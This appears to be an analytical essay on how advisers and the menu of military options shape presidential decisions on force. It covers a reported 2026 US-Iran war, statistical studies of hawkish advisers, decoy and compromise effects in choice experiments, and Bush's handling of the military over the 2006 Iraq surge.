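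Caine presented options at a White House meeting on 18 February that lasted three times as long as scheduled. According to a *New York Times* report summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he warned Trump that a campaign to topple Iran's government carried a high risk of American casualties, could destabilise the region and would significantly deplete American munitions. He also discussed a limited strike to pressure Iran in the negotiations, according to Raw Story's *Trump caught lying about top general's Iran claim*, which quotes the same report. CNN's sources said he could not predict what would follow a regime-change operation. Haber.ba's *Glavni američki general upozorio Trumpa na rizike napada na Iran*, a Bosnian summary of American coverage, adds limited support from allies to the risks he reportedly raised.

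Axios, CNN and *The Washington Post* all reported Caine's worries before the attack began on 28 February. These reports are more credible than most later ones because nobody yet needed to show that they had foreseen a war going badly.

Trump publicly denied that Caine opposed a war. On 23 February he wrote that the general would rather not see one, but thought it would be "something easily won". Israel Hayom (2026) quotes him as adding that Caine had not spoken of "the fake limited strikes" in the press. The newspaper comments that none of this matched Caine's conduct in the meetings. The post is poor evidence of what Trump had heard or believed. He was threatening Iran in the hope of a deal, and admitting that his top general had doubts would have made the threats less convincing.

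One of CNN's sources, who compared Caine's private talks with other officers to what he said at the White House, thought the general was "definitely pulling punches" with Trump. Others told CNN that he wanted to avoid the open clashes that had cost Milley influence. Joe Holstead, a spokesman for the Joint Staff, replied that Caine never pulls punches about operations that endanger troops, and that he gives civilian leaders a full range of options with the risks of each. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said it was completely false that Caine was offering a personal or political opinion. Her denial doesn't address whether he was pulling punches, since an officer can describe serious risks without giving an opinion.

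Trump may also have wanted an option that did not exist. CBS News, cited in The Irish Times' *Beirut airport among Israel's targets in the event of attacks*, reported that he was asking for a severe strike that would shock Iran into negotiating on his terms without causing a wider war. Commanders told him that wars rarely go as planned. Caine's staff could not have produced such an option if Iran was bound to respond with more than a token attack.

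Caine nevertheless had the forces ready. CNN reported that he had organised the largest build-up of American military equipment in the Middle East since the invasion of Iraq. Preparing the forces was his job, but it also meant Trump could order the riskiest plans almost immediately.

### Other people with plans

Binyamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, brought Trump a rival proposal on 11 February. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) carries a *New York Times* reconstruction of the meeting, based on anonymous interviews for a book. Netanyahu and his officials said that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks, would leave Iran's government too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the world's oil, and could lead to an uprising. When the Americans asked about risks, Netanyahu argued that inaction was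 riskier, much as the Joint Chiefs had argued over Vietnam in 1964. Trump said the proposal "sounds good to me".

American intelligence officials worked overnight to separate the proposal into four parts:

- killing Iran's supreme leader
- crippling Iran's capacity to project power and threaten its neighbours
- a popular uprising
- a new, secular government

They judged the first two achievable and the last two detached from reality. CIA director John Ratcliffe told Trump that the regime-change scenarios were "farcical". According to *The Independent*, which also cites the *Times*, Caine said that the Israelis routinely "oversell" and that their plans were not always well developed.

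The analysts did good staff work when they separated Netanyahu's proposal into parts within a day and told the president which ones to disbelieve. But this also made it easier for Trump to go ahead, because he could drop the uprising and keep the two parts they had endorsed. Their judgement of the second part now looks doubtful. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reports that Iran was still attacking commercial ships in the strait in late August. The Americans may have shared some of Netanyahu's optimism about the rest of his proposal, even though they corrected his most extravagant claims.

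Trump had also asked a small group of advisers for options that would put the most pressure on Iran at the least risk. The group included his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and his envoy Steve Witkoff, according to an Axios report summarised in Newsmax's *Joint Chiefs Chair Warns of Prolonged Iran War* (2026). Two sources called Caine a "reluctant warrior" on Iran, but he was the only military leader who had briefed Trump in recent weeks. Ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) describes a smaller National Security Council that bypassed structured planning between departments.

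Trump heard more warnings before he decided. According to Ynet's August summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told him that killing the supreme leader could produce a harder-line government. She also warned that Iran would probably move to close the strait and attack American forces. This account appeared only once the war was going badly, so hindsight may have shaped it.

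Ynet's *How Trump decided to strike Iran*, which summarises the *Times* reconstruction, describes the final meeting on 26 February. Trump asked everyone for their view. Vice President JD Vance opposed the attack but said he would support the president if he went ahead. Caine described the strain on weapons stocks and the difficulty of a long campaign, and made no direct recommendation. Trump said, "I think we need to do it."

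### The search for a way out

Trump had said the war would end within six weeks. Nearly six months later, according to Ynet, it had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members. The supreme leader was among the dead, but his son had succeeded him and showed no sign of surrendering.

By July two senior officers were giving Trump different advice. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had prepared a 10-to-14-day campaign of intensive air strikes. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The U.S. Commander With a Two-Week Plan to Escalate Strikes in Iran*, he thought a heavy attack on Iran's missiles would leave it less able to strike back, so the Americans would use fewer interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. Caine was more worried that interceptors were running low and that bases elsewhere needed them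 too. Spokesmen for both men declined to comment. Regional commanders and chairmen often differ in this way, but Trump at least heard both views.

In August CNN reported that Caine had gone further in private. According to Ynet's summary, *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow* (2026), three sources said he had told senior officials that the United States needed a way out and that air power alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's aims. He spoke to Ratcliffe, Vance and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, so that they would agree on the limits of the remaining options before they met Trump.

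Caine was reportedly more careful in front of Trump. In one meeting he raised concerns and offered alternatives, but added that "we could absolutely wreck them", according to a CNN source quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US Gen. Dan Caine looking for alternatives to military escalation in Iran*. He may have been right, but the remark did not address whether more destruction would make Iran accept a deal. Trump could easily have left thinking that Caine expected success.

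Holstead dismissed the reports about Caine as "anonymous, agenda-driven characterizations" by people who had not been present. A White House official said Caine always gave the president accurate, unbiased information and many options. Caine had told a congressional hearing in July that "airpower has its limits", so that part of the story does not depend on unnamed sources.

Foreign leaders may have restrained Trump more than his own officers did. He said in May that he had been an hour away from ordering strikes, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). He held off partly because Gulf leaders feared that Iran would retaliate against their oil facilities. In late July he seemed ready to approve another large operation, but backed away after Middle Eastern allies gave him a similar warning. Caine was also wary of the July plan, so it is hard to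 say whose doubts mattered more.

### The briefing of 29 October

Cooper briefed Trump at the White House on 29 October on options for attacking Iran. *CENTCOM Chief Briefs Trump on Options for Bombing Iran* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on the news site Antiwar.com, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also attended. The *Journal* did not say what Cooper proposed. Al-Monitor's *CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on Iran strike options* (2026) reported that it was unclear afterwards whether Trump had decided to restart the war.

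*The Atlantic* reported more detail about the options officials gave Trump that week, according to Ynet's *Trump looks for a scapegoat as Iran war drags on* (2026). Current and former defence officials described strikes lasting hours, days or weeks, which were meant to let Trump declare victory. He could also keep up the American naval blockade while threatening more strikes, or decide against further escalation. The first three options look like one operation at three lengths, which planners with little time often produce, but the last two gave Trump a real alternative.

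Political Wire's *Trump Faces Iran Decision Before New Congress* (2026) quotes an NBC report that officials also told Trump the window for a new campaign was closing. They told him this five days before the 3 November elections, which would make it the day of Cooper's visit. They wanted him to act before the new Congress met in January. The political deadline was real, but mentioning it favoured the options involving strikes, because he could continue a blockade without deciding anything new.

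The advisers still did not agree after the elections, in which the Republicans lost control of Congress. The *Journal*, in an article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Trump's Clashing Advisers Press Him to Make Iran War Decision*, relied on unnamed officials for who wanted what:

| Adviser or ally | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Hegseth and Cooper | Return to major combat |
| Rubio and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary | Tighten sanctions and keep the blockade |
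| Vance and Witkoff | Negotiate an end to the war |
| Netanyahu | Strike again |
| Gulf allies | Sceptical of new strikes |

On 5 November Trump met his national security team and said a decision would come "soon" (Ravid, 2026, *Trump meets with national security team, says Iran war decision coming "soon"*). Two weeks later he said he was in no hurry to make major decisions before January (de Guzman, 2026, *'We've Got Time'*). *Trump pushes off Iran strikes by at least a week* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that his advisers were still divided on 23 November and that he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if talks failed. If officials had hoped to hurry him with a deadline, they had not succeeded by then.

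### A full menu and a discounted warning

As the war dragged on, some people close to Trump blamed Hegseth. One outside adviser told *The Atlantic* that Hegseth was "good at telling the president what he wants to hear". The Los Angeles Times' *Trump, weighing new Iran strikes, faces a divided party* (2026) reported that Hegseth faced scrutiny for allegedly misleading Trump about the danger to shipping in the strait. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called such claims false and said Hegseth consistently gave the president a complete picture. Kelly said Trump had full confidence in Hegseth and Caine.

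Even if the accusation is true, it cannot be the whole explanation. Vance had warned about the strait before the war, according to the *Times*, and so had Gabbard, according to the *Journal*. Hegseth's optimism may have made their warnings easier to dismiss, but he could not have hidden the danger from Trump.

Unlike Obama in 2009, who had too few developed options, Trump had plenty, and several people told him about the risks. In *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough*, a critical commentary, O'Neill (2026) argues that General Caine warned Trump but also tempered his advice to preserve his access. That may be true of the August meeting, but for February the stronger evidence is that Trump heard the warnings and gave them little weight.

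A leader can do this more easily when he has many advisers to choose from. In the cheap-talk model, a second adviser with the opposite bias helps a leader who combines both reports. But a leader who believes whichever report he likes best may do worse with each adviser he adds. Suppose a war will last 20 weeks, and each adviser makes an honest, independent estimate whose error follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of four weeks. A leader who believes the shortest estimate will expect a war of just under 18 weeks on average with two advisers, and just over 15 with five. If he averaged the estimates instead, he would expect 20 weeks on average.

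This explanation fits February better than the rest of the year. A president who always believed the most optimistic adviser would probably have attacked in May, and again in July and early November. Trump may instead have understood the risks in February and accepted them. He said after the elections that he would make the same choice again, because Iran could not be allowed to have a nuclear weapon. If that was his reasoning, he and Caine disagreed about whether the goal was worth the danger, and a clearer briefing would not have changed his mind. But *The Atlantic* reported that he was frustrated because advisers had assured him the war would be short. If that is accurate, he had accepted the risks of a much shorter war than the one that followed.

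## Do statistics and experiments show that advice and option sets change choices?

Nobody can rerun Trump's decision on Iran with different advisers, or Obama's review with a well-developed plan for 20,000 troops. Political scientists have instead compared the records of thousands of meetings to see whether presidents chose differently when different people advised them. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested the effect of option sets more directly by showing different sets to different groups of people, but mostly with students choosing consumer goods.

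### Estimating who was a hawk

Hawks are generally inclined to use force, and doves are generally inclined against it. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether presidents acted more aggressively when hawks did more of the talking. The researchers collected records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which a president discussed foreign policy with advisers. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. The researchers divided the records into 104,504 uninterrupted remarks by 1,134 people.

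They needed a measure of hawkishness that did not depend on what people said in the meetings, because otherwise they would have been using the advice to explain itself. They built one in three steps:

1. They took a 1976 survey of American foreign policy leaders, with 2,119 responses, and scored each respondent on fifteen questions, such as whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited.
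2. They trained a statistical model to predict those scores from facts about each respondent, including party, education, decade of birth, and military, combat and diplomatic experience.
3. They gathered the same facts about everyone who spoke at the meetings and used the model to estimate each person's score. They also adjusted for party, because Democrats were the more hawkish party early in the Cold War.

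For one meeting in 1954, this measure of hawkishness gave President Eisenhower a score of 0.38 and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a score of 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores describe types of people better than individuals. A general who had come to hate war would get the same score as a more typical general with the same background. Random errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker, so they are unlikely to have created the study's main result. A more serious problem is that being an officer raises the score, so the measure could partly reflect which department someone worked in. The result still held when the researchers removed current affiliation from the model.

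Research assistants then read the records for decisions that the president had approved and could have had a visible effect on foreign policy. They found 950 decisions aimed at adversaries and classed 702 as conflictual and 248 as cooperative. Conflictual decisions included threats, protests, sanctions and increases in military spending, as well as military attacks. According to the appendix to *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), sending arms to the Chinese Nationalists counted as a conflictual decision towards the Chinese Communists. The results therefore show how hostile American policy was, and only partly whether presidents went to war.

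### Hawkish advice and hostile decisions

Presidents used these meetings to seek advice as well as to announce decisions. In a sample of 258 of these meetings, about a third of the president's remarks asked for information or advice, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. The most hawkish adviser in an administration used about 73% fewer words connected with diplomacy than the least hawkish. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th.

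To connect this advice to decisions, Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' scores at each meeting, giving more weight to advisers who spoke more often. They then estimated how the number of conflictual decisions a meeting would produce would change as this average rose from its lowest value to its highest, holding other factors constant.

| What changes | Conflictual decisions per meeting at its lowest | At its highest |
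|---|---|---|
| Advisers' hawkishness, weighted by how often they spoke | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| The president's own hawkishness | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The number of conflictual decisions triples between the most dovish group of advisers on record and the most hawkish, but a president would hardly ever replace one with the other. The study's coefficient implies that raising the average hawkishness score by 0.1 produces about 35% more conflictual decisions. If seven advisers spoke equally often, and a hawk with a score of 0.7 replaced a dove with a score of 0.4, the expected number would rise by about 14%. That is a substantial effect for one appointment, but it would be hard to notice in any single crisis.

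The result for presidents is much weaker evidence, because there were only eight of them and the model estimated their hawkishness from their backgrounds too. Eisenhower alone accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions, partly because he relied so heavily on formal meetings. Carter and Reagan together account for 85, and many of the records from their years remain classified. The result also does not show that a president's views are unimportant, since the president approved every decision.

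### Did presidents choose advisers who agreed with them?

A hawkish president might appoint hawkish advisers and then make the hostile decisions he already intended to make. Hawkish advice would then accompany hostile decisions without causing them. Jost and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

They first compared meetings within each administration, so that differences between presidents could not produce the result. The effect stayed about the same size. They also found that only 4% to 18% of the variation in hawkishness was between administrations, and the rest was within them. If presidents had simply hired people like themselves, the members of each team would have been much more alike.

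A president can still choose whom to invite. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation, so Johnson's own leanings made the remaining group more hawkish. The result still held when the researchers controlled for the subject under discussion and when they repeated the analysis of formal meetings using only the council's principal members, who had to be represented whatever the president wanted.

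Their last test used monthly data and left out the meetings. For each of 501 months, they averaged the scores of the most senior advisers and counted the new disputes in which the United States and another country threatened, displayed or used force. In the simpler version, a 0.1 higher average was associated with about twice as many disputes, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% more to nearly four times as many. The 501 months also contain far fewer separate teams of advisers, because senior officials usually serve for years.

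Together these tests make it unlikely that presidents' choice of advisers explains the whole pattern. They do not rule out the possibility that a president's own views changed in office. If he became more hostile to Moscow halfway through his term, he might both promote a hawk and make harsher decisions, and comparing meetings within his administration would wrongly attribute those decisions to the hawk's influence. Only randomly assigning advisers would rule this out, and no president will agree to that. I am more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

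### What diplomats and defence officials tell a president

Advisers can differ in what they know as well as in what they want. Schub (*Informing the Leader*, 2022) studied 61 occasions, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, when the United States considered using force. He labelled 475 passages of advice as mainly military or mainly political, and trained a program to sort the rest. Military passages dealt with matters such as the quality and location of an enemy's forces, while political ones dealt with the enemy's resolve, its internal divisions, or the difficulty of turning a victory into a settlement. State Department officials were about 60% more likely than those from other agencies to concentrate on politics.

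State Department advisers also sounded less certain than those at the Pentagon. Schub counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable", which made up 5.6% of the State Department's advice and 4.9% of the advice from the Pentagon's civilians and officers. The gap was wider when each side kept to its own subject. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country. Thomas Mann of the State Department warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain".

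Schub's main explanation is that an enemy's aircraft are easier to count than its supporters. A president who doesn't allow for this may mistake the firmer language of a military option for evidence that it is more likely to work. Schub measured what advisers said, not how leaders used it, so we don't know whether presidents make this mistake. The overall difference is also small, at less than one extra word of doubt per hundred.

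Civilians at the Pentagon and the State Department hardly differed in how much force they wanted. The Pentagon's were more aggressive in 18 crises, the State Department's in 15, and there was no real difference in the other 28. This fits Schake's objection that officials in 2009 did not divide neatly into camps. But Schub left uniformed officers out of this comparison. Richard Betts found in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) that officers were generally no keener than civilians to start an intervention, but tended to want more force once one had begun.

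### Do hawks carry more weight?

An average treats a hawk and a dove who speak equally often as equally influential. Schub and his colleagues have since examined whose recommendations presidents followed, using a random sample from more than 2,000 meetings. According to SRH's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), a summary of a talk Schub gave, two different groups of advisers had more influence: hawks and those who put more effort in before the meeting. Experience and social connections did not seem to help.

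The researchers think hawks win deference, especially from conservative leaders who admire the traits they associate with hawkishness. Experiments on the public give this some indirect support. Jost and Kertzer found in *Armies and Influence* that Americans defer more to officials with military backgrounds, even on non-military issues. Presidents may not defer in the same way, but they have to answer to voters who do.

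Kertzer repeated the finding about hawks in a 2026 seminar. The seminar summary, MIT SSP's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026), says cautiously that hawks "appear to enjoy distinctive advantages". The seminar version deserves less confidence than the published result until other researchers can examine the details. If it is right, a president who invites equal numbers of hawks and doves will still hear a debate that favours force.

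### Why counsel is not the same as the menu

In *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues distinguish three ways advisers exert influence: offering counsel, controlling agendas and applying political pressure. Their statistics are about counsel, so they show what happened when people argued in front of a president, but little about options that somebody had removed before he arrived.

The way the researchers selected and coded their records explains why. They included only meetings the president attended, but William Bundy's working group did most of its work on the Vietnam options in 1964 without Johnson. They also did not count a request for further study as a decision, so Obama's demand for three real options would not have counted, though it was one of the most important things he did in the review. They did not record how many options a president had, how thoroughly the staff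 had developed them, or which ones had disappeared since an earlier draft.

This gap could distort the results in either direction. Hawkish advisers may also have shaped the papers before the meeting, in which case the effect attributed to their arguments came from the menu. Or staff may have narrowed the options so much that hawks and doves had little left to argue about. The statistics would then understate the staff's power. Separating these possibilities would require comparing early drafts with final menus across many decisions.

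### Decoys and middle options

Experiments can change the set of options while keeping everything else the same. Suppose one plan needs 10,000 troops and has a 50% chance of success, and another needs 20,000 and has a 70% chance. Each is better in one respect. An experimenter then adds a third plan that needs 25,000 troops and has a 65% chance. It is worse than the 20,000-troop plan in both respects, so nobody should choose it, but it has a better chance of success than the 10,000-troop plan.

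Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto tested menus like this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), using products such as cars, restaurants and beer. They found that adding the inferior option, called a decoy, could make people more likely to choose the one that clearly beat it. This attraction effect would not occur if people had fixed rankings of the options.

A throwaway option in a military briefing is seldom a decoy in this strict sense. A plan for 60,000 troops is more extreme than one for 20,000, but it isn't worse in every respect, since it might win faster. The relevant finding is therefore the compromise effect. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson reported that products tended to gain customers when they became the middle choice.

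In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Amos Tversky asked one group to choose between two Minolta cameras, and another group to choose from the same two cameras and a more expensive one.

| Camera | Choosing from two | Choosing from three |
|---|---|---|
| $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

When the expensive model was added, the middle camera's share rose from 50% to 57%, while the cheapest camera lost more than half its buyers. If buyers' rankings of the cameras had stayed fixed, the middle camera's share would have stayed the same or fallen as some buyers moved up to the expensive model. Assuming that the groups were alike and that nobody moved to a cheaper camera, adding the expensive model led between 7 and 28 people in every 100 to switch from the cheapest camera to the middle one. The range is wide because we don't know which of the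 original cameras the buyers of the expensive one would otherwise have chosen.

Simonson also found that both effects tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others. He argued that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can defend, and that "it was the middle one" is an easy defence. A president has to justify a war to Congress, the public and his own party, so he may be more vulnerable than a shopper to a well-placed middle option.

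There are good reasons not to apply the camera percentages to a president. The participants made a quick, unimportant choice and had no reason to suspect that anyone had added a camera to influence them. Obama's advisers recognised the tactic when Bruce Riedel used it, and Obama spent weeks complaining about his options. The participants could also choose the expensive camera, whereas the Pentagon told Obama that the troops for its largest option did not exist. An option that everyone has dismissed may do less to make the next largest look moderate.

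### When the attraction effect disappears

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the attraction effect. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appeared when people compared options described by numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. It generally disappeared when people could see or experience the qualities, as in pictures or by tasting a drink. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 produced it reliably.

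Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that nobody should expect the effect under all conditions. People have to notice that one option is plainly worse than another, and they must not already have a strong preference. This is a reasonable defence of the original experiments, but it means the effect is fragile. Anyone using a decoy has to know a good deal about the person choosing.

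In format, a military briefing looks more like the experiments that found an effect, because a president can't sample a war and usually compares troop numbers, costs and timetables on paper. But real plans differ in many other respects, including risks to allies, casualties and the chance of escalation. It would be difficult to write a credible plan that was obviously worse than the staff's favourite in every respect but not obviously worse than the rival plan.

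The compromise effect takes much less to produce, because staff only have to arrange options from small to large, as they tend to do anyway. The failed replications were mainly about the attraction effect, so they are weaker evidence against the claim that people favour the middle option. The compromise effect is therefore the more plausible danger in military menus, though most of the evidence for it is about shopping.

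### Are experienced officials any different?

Describing the same options differently can change which one people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain programme. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it.

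When advisers describe inaction as failure, a leader may see it as a certain loss and accept a military gamble that he would refuse if they described the same facts as a chance to keep most of what he had.

Politicians also seem to be influenced by how options are presented. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave similar tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018). The description of the options strongly affected how much risk the politicians would take. The politicians were also more likely than other citizens to stay with a policy when it was labelled the status quo, and to keep investing in a failing course they had already spent money on. So a staff that gets its plan accepted as the existing policy may gain an advantage with the people who are supposed to review it.

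Kertzer's *Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had given both to political elites and to members of the public. It concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This makes it harder to dismiss an experiment just because its participants were ordinary people. It doesn't show that every effect carries over, since "elites" is a broad category and very few of its members have had to decide whether to start a war.

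Presidents also consult other people, who might catch a mistake. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on whether groups reduce biases that can favour conflict. The experiments tested the tendencies to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it, to see harmful acts as intentional, and to gamble to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people.

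This suggests that a meeting may not correct a slanted briefing, because all the members may react to it in the same way, and a shared fear of loss gives none of them a reason to object. But the researchers did not test decoys or middle options. A group might do better against those, because one adviser can change the discussion by asking why there is no option between 10,000 and 40,000 troops.

### The experiment that is missing

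No published experiment appears to have tested presidents, cabinet ministers or their senior advisers with sets of military options that differed only by a decoy, a throwaway option or a missing plan. A closer test, Kaisa Herne's *Decoy Alternatives in Policy Choices* (1997), found attraction and compromise effects in choices between public policies, but the choices were hypothetical.

The nearest military test is *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making* (1997), by Alex Mintz, Nehemia Geva and colleagues. They gave US Air Force officers an international crisis to resolve on a computer. Some officers could see every option from the start, while others received new options as they worked. This difference affected both how the officers compared the options and which ones they chose. An option's chances may therefore depend on when it arrives, and Cartwright's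 plan for 20,000 troops might have fared differently if Obama had seen it in September. But the study did not test whether adding a bad option made another look better. Its participants were also military officers, who in a real crisis would be more likely to draw up the options than to choose among them.

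## What can a leader do about a narrow menu, and what does it cost?

A president who dislikes his options can ask for more, as Obama did in 2009. Asking is easy, but planners need time to develop a good option, and if his officers oppose it, choosing it may hurt him politically.

### Why another option takes so long

Davidson and colleagues found that senior civilians may wait weeks for a single workable course of action because deployment schedules take so much work. Civilian review then makes the plan more thorough but can add weeks or months. By then events may have overtaken the plan, as they repeatedly did over Syria.

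In a fast crisis, the president may have to choose among one developed plan, a few rough ones and doing nothing. A president reviewing a long war has more time. George W. Bush had most of 2006 to find an alternative in Iraq, and his main constraint was political.

### The price of overruling officers

Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, attributes much of this penalty to public confidence in the armed forces. During the Iraq War, an average of 76% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military, compared with 40% for the presidency. Bush was in a weaker position than these averages suggest in June 2006, when 73% had confidence in the military and only 33% in the presidency (Gallup, *June Wave 1*, 2026).

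In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Force* (2017), James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp used survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews to test how officers' views affect public support for military interventions abroad. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that senior military leaders supported or opposed the intervention. According to Payne, military opposition reduced public support by as much as 7%. Military endorsement raised it by less.

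A shift of that size could deprive a president of majority support if the public were closely divided, but it would hardly matter for a very popular or very unpopular war. The experiments also tested one piece of information in isolation. In a real dispute, the president would respond and the officers' objections might be in the news for weeks, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

Other surveys suggest that many people think presidents should follow their generals' advice. In one that Payne cites, 83% of civilians thought that a president at war should "basically follow the advice of the generals", up from 67% in 1998. In 2019, more than 45% said a president should follow senior officers' advice on using forces in battle even if he disagreed with it. People are more willing to let a president of their own party overrule the military, so overruling his officers is riskiest for a president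 when they agree with the opposition.

Confidence in both the military and the presidency has fallen since the Iraq War, but the gap between them has barely changed. In June 2026 Gallup found 61% confidence in the military and 27% in the presidency, a gap of 34 points, compared with 36 during the war. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reports a steeper fall in a Reagan Institute poll, where the share with "a great deal" of confidence in the military dropped from 70% in 2018 to 41%. The 41% covers only the strongest answer, so it isn't comparable with Gallup's 61%.

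Confidence in the military and the presidency also differs widely by party. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports a gap between Republicans and Democrats of 46 points for the military and 70 for the presidency. Among independents, 61% had confidence in the military and 20% in the presidency. If President Trump overruled his officers, he would probably lose the most confidence among independents, because only 4% of Democrats had confidence in the presidency to begin with.

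### Four ways to avoid an open fight

Payne interviewed dozens of former officials and senior officers about how Bush and Obama handled disagreements with the military over Iraq. He identified four strategies and suggested that a president's choice among them depends on how strongly he holds his view and how much it differs from the military's.

| Strategy | What the president does | What he gains | What he gives up | When Payne expects it |
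|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring | Accepts the officers' recommendation | Almost no political risk | His own policy | Weak view, large gap |
| Horse-trading | Bargains over numbers or dates, or offers something else the officers want | Their acquiescence | Part of his policy, or a concession elsewhere | Weak view, small gap |
| Side-stepping | Turns to other officers, serving or retired, who agree with him | Most of his policy, with military backing | The trust of the officers he bypassed | Strong view, large gap |
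| Stacking the deck | Shapes the recommendation before officers make it, or appoints people likely to make it | Most of his policy, apparently on military advice | Time, and anything the officers won't agree to include | Strong view, small gap |

The categories can overlap. Obama had promised to withdraw combat troops from Iraq within 16 months of taking office. General Raymond Odierno, the commander there, wanted 23 months, and Obama accepted a 19-month plan that the military had drafted. Payne counts this as deference, but it also looks like a bargain. Obama did take the middle option here, and he called it "good politically" because it showed he listened to his commanders.

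Payne developed his categories from a single war, so that war can't test them. It can still show what each strategy involves, because Bush used all four between the summer of 2006 and January 2007.

### The Iraq surge

By spring 2006 Iraq was close to civil war. General George Casey, the American commander, planned to hand security over to Iraqi forces and withdraw American troops as conditions allowed. He believed the violence came from unresolved political disputes, and that more American troops would suppress it only temporarily. The Joint Chiefs also doubted a larger force would work. They feared it would put intolerable strain on the Army and Marine Corps and leave too few troops for a crisis elsewhere.

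That spring Bush told Stephen Hadley, his national security adviser, that Casey's plan wasn't working, and by 12 June he had concluded that it could not work. Yet in July he told reporters that he relied on Casey's judgement. Over the summer he let Casey try twice to secure Baghdad with plans that depended on Iraqi troops, many of whom never appeared. Meanwhile, Casey thought he had the president's support.

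Part of the reason was the congressional elections in November. Democratic leaders were calling for a phased withdrawal, which was closer to the commanders' position than to Bush's. Several retired generals had also publicly demanded that Bush replace Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. Feaver, then on the National Security Council staff, thought Bush feared that serving officers would resign or take their objections to Congress. Hadley also wanted the request for a new strategy to come from the military, because he thought an open split in wartime would be a constitutional crisis.

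The White House therefore hinted at its doubts. Its staff sent Casey about fifty pointed questions meant to make him reconsider, and at a meeting on 17 August Bush said of the Iraqi forces, "If they can't do it, we will." Casey defended his plan. He later told Payne, "I gave him one option, which was our plan," and said he should have offered several, but Bush had never clearly asked for them. When a president hides his doubts to protect himself politically, his staff lose a reason to look for alternatives.

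In October Hadley gave General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a study by a member of Hadley's staff that proposed sending five more brigades. Hadley hoped the idea would emerge from the military's own review. On 17 November, after the Republicans had lost the elections and Bush had announced Rumsfeld's departure, Hadley told the officials running the formal review that they had to give the president the option of a surge.

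The White House was also getting advice from outside the chain of command. Meghan O'Sullivan, Hadley's deputy for Iraq, had spent months talking to General David Petraeus, who was in Kansas rewriting the Army's counterinsurgency manual. She asked how many troops he would want if he were the commander, and he replied, "Everything you can get your hands on." General Jack Keane, a retired vice chief of the Army, argued for a surge and briefed Bush in December. Odierno, who was about to become Casey's deputy, quietly consulted Petraeus and Keane. Casey had by now accepted an increase of about 9,000 troops, and was surprised to hear that Washington was discussing a larger one of five brigades.

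Bush still needed the Joint Chiefs' support. In December he visited them in their conference room, which Rumsfeld had refused to enter, and promised to enlarge the Army and Marine Corps in return for their support. The promise addressed their fear of overstretch, though only slowly, because the services would have to recruit and train the new troops. It did not address their doubts about whether the surge would succeed. Bush later said he had wanted to avoid a leaked quarrel that might encourage Republicans to oppose war funding. In January 2007 he announced the five brigades and put Petraeus in command.

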